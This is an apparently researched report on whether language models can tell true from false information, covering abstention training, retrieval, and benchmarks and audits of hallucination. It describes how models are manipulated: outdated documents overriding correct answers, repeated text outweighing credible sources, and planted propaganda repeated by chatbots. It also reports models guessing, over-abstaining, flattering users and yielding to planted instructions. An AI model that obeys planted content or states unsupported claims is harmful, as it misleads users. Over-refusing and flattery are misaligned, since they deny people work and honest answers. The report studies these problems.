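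Suppose half of the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 0.5 above and below the average, and with a penalty of 9, they are 4.5 above and below it. After the division, both distances become 1, so the training signal is the same whatever the penalty. He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, because large penalties made training unstable. The scaling applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it doesn't move the threshold.

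When the researchers raised the accuracy target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, short of the 90% target. A 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of 0.1 percentage points when the researchers pooled all the questions.

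The larger model did much worse than that average on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, where it fell short by an average of 36.8 points. A version trained without any reward for abstaining fell short by 37.2. The abstention-trained model had a better overall score, which implies that it refused more questions, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues explain that errors on this kind of test often reflect missing knowledge, so a confidence target helps less. In mathematics, their model could distinguish many of the problems it would solve from those it would not, and its wrong answers fell much faster than its right ones as the target rose.

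### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training can also teach a model to guess. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, training Llama to imitate right answers raised its share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%. They suggest that a model trained to give answers it doesn't know also learns to give unsupported answers to other questions.

Gekhman and colleagues studied this effect in 2024. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as showing that fine-tuning on new facts can lower a model's error rate at first and raise it later. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier work found more errors when new facts made up a larger share of the training examples. The newly learned answers also became more probable in unrelated contexts.

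*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) rebuilt the 2024 test. The researchers sorted facts by whether the model already knew them, trained it on a mixture of known and unknown ones, and then asked it about known facts left out of the training. The model had reliably answered questions about those facts before, so the researchers interpret new errors as forgetting. Some of the forgotten facts may still be recoverable, since Davidson and colleagues found that training on unrelated facts damages recall much more than recognition.

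One remedy is to choose training examples that match what the base model has already learned. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that this reduced false answers without harming general abilities. Another remedy is to replace the answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues did this for questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%. The same method made a model abstain on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. Before the training, it had solved 83.0% of them.

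### Guessing less and rejecting falsehoods

Abstention only helps when the model is uncertain, and a model may be as certain of a popular misconception as it is of a fact. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60. Another 30 concern obscure facts, which it guesses correctly one time in ten. On the remaining 10 it has learned a misconception, which it states as confidently as the 60 facts. If it always answers, it gets 63 right and 37 wrong. If it abstains on the 30 obscure questions, it gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and all 10 wrong answers are misconceptions.

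Better calibration would not solve this. The model is right on 60 of the 70 questions it answers confidently, so a calibrated model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would be 86% confident in each. With a confidence target of 75%, it would give all 70 answers, including the ten misconceptions. Raising the target to 90% would make it withhold all 70, including the 60 facts. To do better, it needs some evidence of which claims are false, beyond its overall error rate.

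Rewards for right answers can provide such a sign, because someone has to supply the correct answers for scoring. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often after post-training. The correction may also extend to questions not used in training, as it seemed to when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on TruthfulQA. Wei and colleagues found that their training reduced wrong answers even among those Llama gave with high confidence, so it did more than suppress low-confidence guesses.

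However, Wei and He and their colleagues used no benchmarks designed to test misconceptions. When a developer reports fewer false answers, the model may therefore have improved only on questions about obscure facts. Reporting results separately for obscure facts and misconceptions, with the abstention rate for each, would show whether the model had also learned to reject falsehoods.

### Retrieval moves the problem into the prompt

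In retrieval, a program searches the web or a collection of documents and puts the results in the model's prompt. The results can supply a fact the model never learned or evidence against a misconception. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, retrieval raised the original Qwen model's right answers from 22.7% to 38.6% and cut its wrong ones from 61.4% to 46.5%. The original Llama model also gave more right answers, but it abstained less, and its wrong answers rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. Combining retrieval with abstention training worked best, giving Llama 44.4% right answers and 18.8% wrong ones.

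The retrieved documents may disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, even when the questions were unambiguous. It also reports a test in which GPT-5.4-Mini was given documents that disagreed on contentious questions. About 51% of the claims in the model's answers were supported by one document and contradicted by another. Asking for a more balanced answer lowered this only to about 50%.

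*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) tested which sources models prefer when two documents conflict. The researchers showed pairs of tables to 13 open models. Each pair described the same person, place or product but differed in one detail, such as the person's profession. The subjects were invented so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media users.

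Repetition reversed this preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over a single table from a government agency, and the probabilities shifted by an average of 30 percentage points. Two identical tables from different users shifted them by 34 points. But when one table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's table. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of independent sources.

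This would be difficult for any reader, because only the source could settle the question. Yet when "Can't be answered" was an option, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less. The tests also used older models, which had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a current model that reasons might do better.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to give the same answers whether or not tables were repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. The training made the model more consistent, even when the source it preferred was wrong.

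A document can also override a correct answer that a model has learned. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested this with 317 real changes in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One outdated document made Llama 3.1 8B abandon 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 7B 37%. When the prompt also told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The models correctly followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, a benefit they would lose by ignoring documents altogether.

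Having a model judge its documents before answering has so far helped little. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, models sometimes identified a document as possibly outdated and followed it anyway. Similarly, the Llama model of Slocum and colleagues learned from documents that it could identify as false. When Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rate documents for trustworthiness first, its TruthfulQA score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. On the full test of 817 questions, that is a gain of little more than one question.

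Models may find more credible sources when they search more carefully. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that 85.8% of GPT-5's sources were credible when it used its slower "thinking" mode, compared with 69.8% otherwise. But GPT-5 switched to that mode automatically, and in only 58 of 600 conversations, so different questions may explain some of the gap.

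Large models did far better when the prompt stated exactly when a document had stopped applying. In another experiment, *Stale-Document Poisoning* gave models the same 50 old recommendations twice, once with a current date when the advice was still valid and once with a later date. Changing only the date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also included each recommendation's expiry date, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

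A search program can also use dates by ranking newer documents higher. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Even a correct publication date doesn't show when advice stopped applying. Few web pages include that information, so someone would have to add it or train a model to infer it from other documents.

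## How released models score on tests of factual answers

The companies behind the leading models combine filtering, post-training and retrieval, but publish few of the details. Outsiders can still ask a finished model questions and count its wrong answers. A wrong answer may come from a falsehood in the training data, a guess about an obscure fact or a bad search result, and most tests count all three alike. To use scores to estimate when models will reliably separate true from false information in their training data, we need to know which kinds of error a test counts.

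### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. In 2021, Lin and colleagues reported results for models including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

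Larger models did better on most language tasks, but they were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA. We would expect this if models learn false answers from their training text, so Lin and colleagues thought that fine-tuning with an objective other than imitating web text was more promising than making models bigger.

Later models have had that kind of post-training and score much higher. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored about 85 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, although it had documents to read. But scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because they depend on the grader. For example, human graders gave Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned Alpaca a much lower score than an automated judge did.

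The test has also become much less informative. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so recent training corpora probably contain them, along with articles that discuss them, and a model may answer correctly because it saw the answers in training. Famous myths are also an easy case, because many web pages now mention them only to debunk them. Many other tests become uninformative even faster. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now reach top scores within months on tests that were meant to stay hard for years.

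### SimpleQA and obscure facts

The best-known later tests mostly cover little-known facts instead of misconceptions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They collected short questions that were hard for GPT-4 and had only one indisputable answer. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the results distinguish a model that guesses from one that abstains.

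*HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, each correctly answered fewer than 40% of 4,326 factual questions. The models often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that the SimpleQA test had incorrect answers in its key, too many questions on some topics and many near-duplicates. Their cleaned version has 1,000 questions. When they published it in September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5.

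That score is an F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, the harmonic mean of the two shares is

F1 = 2*C*/(*N* + *A*).

Models that give different numbers of wrong answers can have the same F1. Suppose one model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 50 right. Its F1 is 100/180, or 55.6%, and it gives 30 wrong answers. Another model that attempts all 100 and gets 55.6% right has the same F1 but gives about 44 wrong answers. The formula also does little to discourage guessing. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2*q* to the numerator, where *q* is the model's probability of being right. At an F1 of 55.6%, answering therefore raises the expected F1 whenever *q* is above about 28%.

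On SimpleQA Verified, abstention training hardly improved the reliability of answers from He and colleagues' larger model.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

The newest results come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis gives models no web search or other tools, and another model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

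The test has three main measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model gains from answering only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The hallucination rate is

incorrect/(incorrect + partial + not attempted),

which leaves correct answers out entirely. To find how many wrong answers a user would get, we have to multiply the rate by the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 55 of 100 questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 59%, the first gives 0.59 × 45, or about 27, wrong answers. With a rate of 11%, the second gives about 5.

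Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67.

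The table combines these figures. Values marked "about" are missing from the firm's articles and are calculated from the net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones.

| Model and reasoning effort | Right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | about 57 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65 | 50 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 11 | 5 |
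| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 4 | 2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, which puts its accuracy between 65% and 79%. It gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it did not get right, or between 12 and 21 of every 100 questions asked.

Fable 5.2 has about five times the hallucination rate of Carbon, but it gives only two to three times as many wrong answers, because it knows more. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 21 more right answers and about 7 more wrong ones, so Carbon is preferable only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right one does good. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing anything. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

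*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), an article on a trade site, reports a lower figure for Carbon. Both figures come from the same version of the test, so the revision can't explain the difference. It is probably due to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. The 11% is for high effort, and the leaderboard lists Carbon at 4% for medium effort. Voss doesn't give the effort level, but 4.2% fits only the medium setting.

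With more reasoning, Carbon was more likely to give a wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer correctly, much as GPT-5.4 accepted more false answers after reasoning in the tests by Davidson and colleagues. The 4.2% that Voss describes as the rate "on factual questions" is the share of wrong answers among questions that Carbon did not answer correctly, though the wording suggests a share of all questions. Voss places Carbon among models that answer at least 45% correctly, so it was wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions.

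These results are only indirect evidence of how models handle false training text. If a model has absorbed a falsehood and states it, the grader counts a wrong answer. The number of wrong answers is therefore an upper limit on the number of absorbed falsehoods that the test brought out. That limit is about 5 per 100 questions for Carbon and 2 for Argon. Both limits are low, but the test's designers did not select for questions with popular wrong answers, and specialised questions about law or software probably attract fewer misconceptions than questions about diet or vaccines. For a model that guesses often, the limit is too high to be useful.

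### One unchanged test over ten months

Scores show a meaningful trend only if the questions stay the same, and the original AA-Omniscience allows such a comparison from November 2025 to September 2026. The November figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from Jackson and colleagues. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* gives the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts its accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. The rate for GPT-5.5 comes from arrowtsx.dev's June 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way*, and its accuracy comes from an Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The September figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The last column multiplies the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly.

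| Model | Tested by | Right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 64 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53 | 88 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 57 | 86 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63 | 51 | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50 | 15 | 8 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half at OpenAI and by about four fifths at Google in ten months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models learned more facts, but their hallucination rate rose slightly. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the number of wrong answers fell by 18. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 86%, the gain in accuracy would have removed only about 5 wrong answers, so the other 13 came from declining to answer more often. Google's improvement came entirely from declining more often, since Argon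 got slightly fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro.

Most of the recent progress is therefore the kind that abstention training can produce. It makes models safer to use, but declining to answer does not identify which of two conflicting claims is true.

The rate doesn't fall steadily across the industry either. In the June figures, it was 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, another large Chinese model. Claude Fable 5 had a rate of 48%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 about seven months earlier, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 36%. On version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, up from 50% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Such large differences between models of the same period suggest that the rate depends heavily on how each developer trains a model to handle uncertainty.

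Small changes in the table may not be meaningful. A later leaderboard lists Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy instead of 53%, although the test did not change.

### How combining tests creates false trends

Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the original test and 4% on version 1.1 a month later, though the model had not changed. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's 88% on the original test with Argon's 4% on version 1.1 would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

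For the revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. The corrections could explain why the two models fared so differently. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked as hallucinating. Such cases would make up a large share of Argon's few errors but only a small share of GPT-6 Astra's many.

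Combining results from different tests is even riskier, because the tasks differ and "hallucination rate" can have a different denominator in each. Voss reports rates from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which checks whether a model adds unsupported claims when it summarises a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of only 3.3% on that test. Yet Jackson and colleagues use a September 2025 version of the same model as an example of high knowledge with low reliability, because it guessed so often on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall of obscure facts.

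### HalluHard and longer conversations

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations rather than on single questions, so early mistakes can carry over into later answers. Each conversation starts from one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medicine and coding. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference given for it fails a check or its content lacks support.

Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, hallucinated in 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Hallucination rates varied considerably with how far into the conversation the model was, how much it reasoned, and the type of material.

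Comparing the 60% on HalluHard with the 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Omniscience does not show that Claude improved. HalluHard does not exclude facts that the model got right, and its open-ended questions leave more room for invented details. The two HalluHard results can be compared with each other, and they show that the same model was wrong about half as often when it could search. The remaining 30% shows that a model can still write unsupported claims when it has search. The 60%, measured without search, is more relevant to what the model had learned in training.

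### Audits of chatbots in use

Fixed benchmarks tend to leave out recent claims. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a review of Google's FACTS tests, notes that the tests do not cover rapidly changing information and that they use Wikipedia as the source of correct answers to questions about stored knowledge. Journalists and fact-checkers have instead tested chatbots on current claims, usually in the form the public uses.

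NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites, tests ten leading chatbots with provably false claims about subjects in the news. In its September 2025 audit, the chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. This is one of the few long-running measurements that got worse during a year when AI models improved on most other tests.

Some of those claims were planted. Euronews (2025) describes one that six of the chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated as fact. Several cited sites in the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Russian propaganda. The links show that these chatbots had retrieved the claim from the web. It didn't need to be in their training data, so a model that perfectly separated true from false in that data could still have repeated it. Wider use of search might also explain part of the rise from 18% to 35%, since a model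 without search has no information about last week's rumours and is more likely to decline to answer.

Public broadcasters have run larger tests on ordinary news questions. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) describes one in which journalists from 22 organisations, in 18 countries and 14 languages, questioned ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found errors in 51% of answers about the news. As with the NewsGuard audit, chatbots need search to answer most of these questions, so the errors include misread articles as well as false information learned in training.

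The most recent audit of this kind is by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that in a trial earlier in 2026, chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. The charity tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and several versions of Gemini through developer interfaces. According to Full Fact, Google replied that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. Both may be right, because a website can run a different version of a model from the developer interface, with different instructions and with search switched on.

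For its new benchmark, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff checked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. The recurring errors were subtler ones, in which chatbots presented outdated policies and figures as current or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it.

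Outdated answers can come from old text in the corpus or from an old page the chatbot has just retrieved, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Asking the same question every day can catch occasional errors that most tests miss. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one day in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test of it, but will give about seven wrong answers if asked daily for ten weeks.

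Results from separate audits can't be combined to show a trend. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that ChatGPT-4o answered 78% of questions about the 2024 British general election correctly, and the rest falsely or only partly correctly. Full Fact asked different questions and used different criteria, and the Reuters Institute warns that results can vary with how accuracy is judged.

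### Which goals the tests measure

Most published scores come from SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, but neither test closely matches any of the five partial goals. Both measure whether a model knows a fact and whether it abstains when it doesn't. Abstaining is part of the fifth goal, answering reliably in use, but neither test includes the loaded questions that real users ask.

| Partial goal | Closest tests of released models | Main weakness |
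|---|---|---|
| Recognising false statements when asked | PolitiFact claims, Full Fact's trial | Published verdicts may be in the corpus |
| Preferring what is true to what sounds true | TruthfulQA | Old, public questions |
| Learning more from reliable sources | None | Corpora are mostly secret |
| Resisting consistent falsehoods | NewsGuard, in part | Claims can arrive through search |
| Answering reliably in use | HalluHard, NewsGuard, Full Fact | Different methods, few repeated series |

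The largest test of the first goal uses claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues had 15 models predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims from an 18-year period, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The models did poorly, but improved when they were given selected evidence.

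Each claim had six possible ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so a model could be marked wrong for choosing a neighbouring label even when it correctly classified a claim as false. This makes models look worse at detecting falsehoods than they are. But PolitiFact's verdicts are on the web, and a model trained on them can score well by reproducing them. New claims that no fact-checker has reviewed would avoid this problem, but someone would have to establish whether they were true before the test could be scored.

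For the second goal, a tester needs to know how often the true and false versions occur in the corpus. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count them. TruthfulQA assumes the misconceptions it covers are common in training text, which was probably right in 2021 but may no longer be, at least for the questions the test made famous. Wen and colleagues' test of truth versus plausibility is better designed, but they ran it on checkpoints of open models, not the leading commercial ones.

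The third and fourth goals have no adequate test. A released model might learn more from a medical journal than from a gossip site, or it might repeat whichever claim appeared more often in its training data. Both would produce the same answer wherever the journal's claim is also the more common one. NewsGuard's audits include falsehoods spread by organised campaigns, but they can't separate what a chatbot learned in training from what it retrieved. Running the same prompts with search switched off would help, as would a comparison with a model trained before the campaign began, although that model would also differ in other ways.

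Researchers could run a more direct test on an open model such as Olmo without any new training. They could search its corpus for claims on which sources disagree, record how reliable each source is on other matters, and then ask the model about those claims. If it gave the answer from the more reliable sources even when that was the minority version, and newer releases did so more often, that would be evidence of progress on the third goal. No current leaderboard provides such evidence.

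Even with suitable questions, existing tests are too small to confirm the error rate in a strict forecast. If a model answered all 3,000 questions on AA-Omniscience v1.1 correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its true error rate on similar questions was below about one in a thousand. If it got even one wrong, the test could not confirm a rate that low with the same confidence. The answer key would also have to be almost perfect. If 1% of its answers were wrong, a model that was always right would appear to make ten errors per thousand answers.

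## Dated forecasts, surveys and the speed at which past flaws were fixed

The best trend in the test scores covers only ten months, but two other kinds of evidence go back further. Since 2023, executives and researchers have publicly predicted when models would stop making things up, and several of their deadlines have passed. A November 2026 study measured how long other well-known flaws of language models lasted after researchers described them.

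### Predictions that have come due

Nearly all of these predictions are about hallucination, which is a broader problem than separating true from false training text. A developer can reduce hallucination by teaching a model to abstain or to search the web, without making it better at recognising a false document. A model that sorted its training data perfectly would still get obscure birthdays wrong. The predictions are therefore more useful for judging how well insiders forecast this kind of progress than for estimating when models will reliably sort their training data.

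Several of the earliest forecasts appear in an Associated Press article, O'Brien (2023), *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*. Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, made a prediction for 2024 and quoted one by Mustafa Suleyman. Raza Habib made his forecast at a London conference, as Royle (2024) reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*.

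| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2023 | "a much, much better place" in 18 to 24 months | Partly missed |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI | June 2023 | "largely eliminated by 2025" | Missed on hard tests |
| Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard | For 2024 | Models will "begin to stop" making things up | Too vague to score |
| Raza Habib, Humanloop | April 2024 | Solved "within a year" | Missed |
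| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | November 2024 | Largely trustworthy answers are several years away | Not yet due |
| Emily Bender, University of Washington | August 2023 | "This isn't fixable" | No deadline |

Altman was answering a professor in Delhi who works on recipe-writing models and worried about invented ingredients. He added that by then "we won't still talk about these", which turned out to be wrong. In June 2025, when his two years were up, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) described a US health department report that cited nonexistent studies and a newspaper's summer reading list that attributed invented books to real authors. It also cited a database with more than 30 legal decisions from May 2025 alone in which lawyers had relied on hallucinated material. Whether models were in "a much, much better place" depends on what Altman meant by that phrase.

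An argument about a bet made Suleyman's forecast easier to score. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, offered to bet $25,000 against it, then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro gave between 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, roughly two to two and a half times that limit. Those questions are hard, and the same models may well have been right on more than 80% of ordinary ones. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra gave 19 wrong answers per 100 on the same test and Gemini 4 Argon gave 8. At least these two models therefore met Suleyman's lenient definition on a hard test, 9 to 21 months late, depending on whether "by 2025" meant the end of that year or the start.

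Unusually, Crovitz, the co-chief executive of NewsGuard, wrote directly about training data. He called the internet "a cesspool of misinformation" but expected developers to fix the problem because companies and governments pay for trustworthy answers. NewsGuard's later audits do little to support his forecast, since the share of false claims that chatbots repeated nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The much lower rates in these audits don't show a downward trend from 2023, when NewsGuard found rates of 80–98% for ChatGPT and Google's Bard, because it was then deliberately trying to provoke those two chatbots into failing.

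Crovitz's evidence that the problem could be fixed was Microsoft's Copilot, which had access to NewsGuard's ratings of news sources and its catalogue of known false claims. Copilot could consult these like source labels when it answered. NewsGuard sells them, so Crovitz had a financial interest in this fix. Copilot was among the six chatbots that repeated a planted Russian claim in the 2025 audit, although it may no longer have been using the ratings.

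One of his examples shows how the task can get harder while developers work on it. In 2010 a satirical website published a piece about the suicide of Benjamin Netanyahu's psychiatrist, who did not exist. In 2023 another site apparently used AI to rewrite it as news, and Iranian government broadcasters spread the story. The original site had described itself as satirical, but the rewritten version gave readers and models no such warning until its publisher corrected the headline.

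Habib, whose company makes tools for developers of language models, gave the most specific reason for his date. He said that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" before developers train them on human preferences and that this training undoes the calibration, so developers only had to preserve it. Nakkiran and colleagues later found much the same pattern, but Habib's date was far too early. His deadline passed in April 2025, and the large increase in abstention by OpenAI's and Google's models showed up on AA-Omniscience only 17 months later. Even perfect calibration would not have removed misconceptions that a model states as confidently as facts.

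Bender, a linguist, gave no date, so her forecast can be refuted but never confirmed. She also predicted, more testably, that tuning could make models right more often but that the remaining failures would probably be obscure and harder for readers to notice. Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions fit this fairly well, since the recurring errors were subtle ones such as outdated figures. The evidence supports her explanation less well. She argued that when a model's text is correct, "that is by chance", which is hard to reconcile with the finding that probes trained to detect truth in statements about numbers also work on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

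The least ambitious forecasts in O'Brien's article have proved the most accurate. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, expected models to continue making errors at "some rate". Shane Orlick, the president of the marketing company Jasper AI, doubted the problem would ever disappear but thought models would "continue to get better and better". Bill Gates came closest to the question of sorting true from false information when he wrote in July 2023 that models "can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction", but he gave no date more specific than "over time".

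Altman, Suleyman and Habib, the three people who gave a clear deadline, all ran companies that sold language models or tools for building with them, and all three deadlines were too early. The sample is small, but it is a reason to add time to the next such forecast.

### Prediction markets and a survey of researchers

On the website Manifold, people bet play money on future events. In November 2025, traders in *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 8%. Traders in *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* put the chance at 45% in December 2025 and had lowered it to 40% by February 2026.

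If the chance is the same every year, a 40% chance by the end of 2028 corresponds to about 16% a year, and the cumulative chance would reach 50% in early 2030. But only about 250 people had traded in this market, and the February price predates the models that sharply reduced wrong answers in September.

The markets' resolution terms are a bigger problem than their prices. The same person created both markets and decides how they resolve, based only on whether the hallucination problem "has been fixed or still exists". In the comments, the creator offered several conflicting standards. The answer would be no if the creator could copy someone's prompt and get a hallucination, but yes if a reputable article reported that hallucinations had fallen by 95% or more. A model could easily meet both conditions at once. Suppose an early model got 30% of some set of questions wrong. A 95% reduction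 would leave an error rate of 1.5%, fifteen times the one in a thousand in the strict forecast described earlier, and anyone who looked for a failure would find one.

One trader asked whether a system would count if it was right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise said it didn't know. Another suggested a threshold of less than about 3% wrong answers on SimpleQA, with more than half of the questions attempted. Gemini 4 Argon is already close to those numbers on a different test, version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, where it gets about 2% wrong and attempts about half. Its error rate is low largely because it often declines to answer.

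The creator also decided that the 2028 market covers complete products, including web search and citations. A bet on yes could pay out even if models became no better at judging their training text, so the 40% is best read as an estimate for the fifth partial goal, answering reliably in use.

Researchers seem to be more doubtful than executives. The 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, includes a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 60% doubted that problems with factuality and trustworthiness would be solved soon. The survey covers more people than the executives' public forecasts do, and few respondents were selling a chatbot. But "soon" could mean two years to one respondent and ten to another, so the figure can't be turned into a date. The respondents also answered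 before most of the models compared on AA-Omniscience existed.

### How long published flaws have lasted

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, chose 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the tests on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a line to show how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then divided the fitted effect at the end of September 2026 by the effect in the original paper, and called the finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

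| Verdict | Number of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, fabricating citations, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucinations in niche subjects, invented software packages, yielding to planted instructions |
| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praise that follows the user's preference, favouring one's own output as a judge, uneven "random" numbers |

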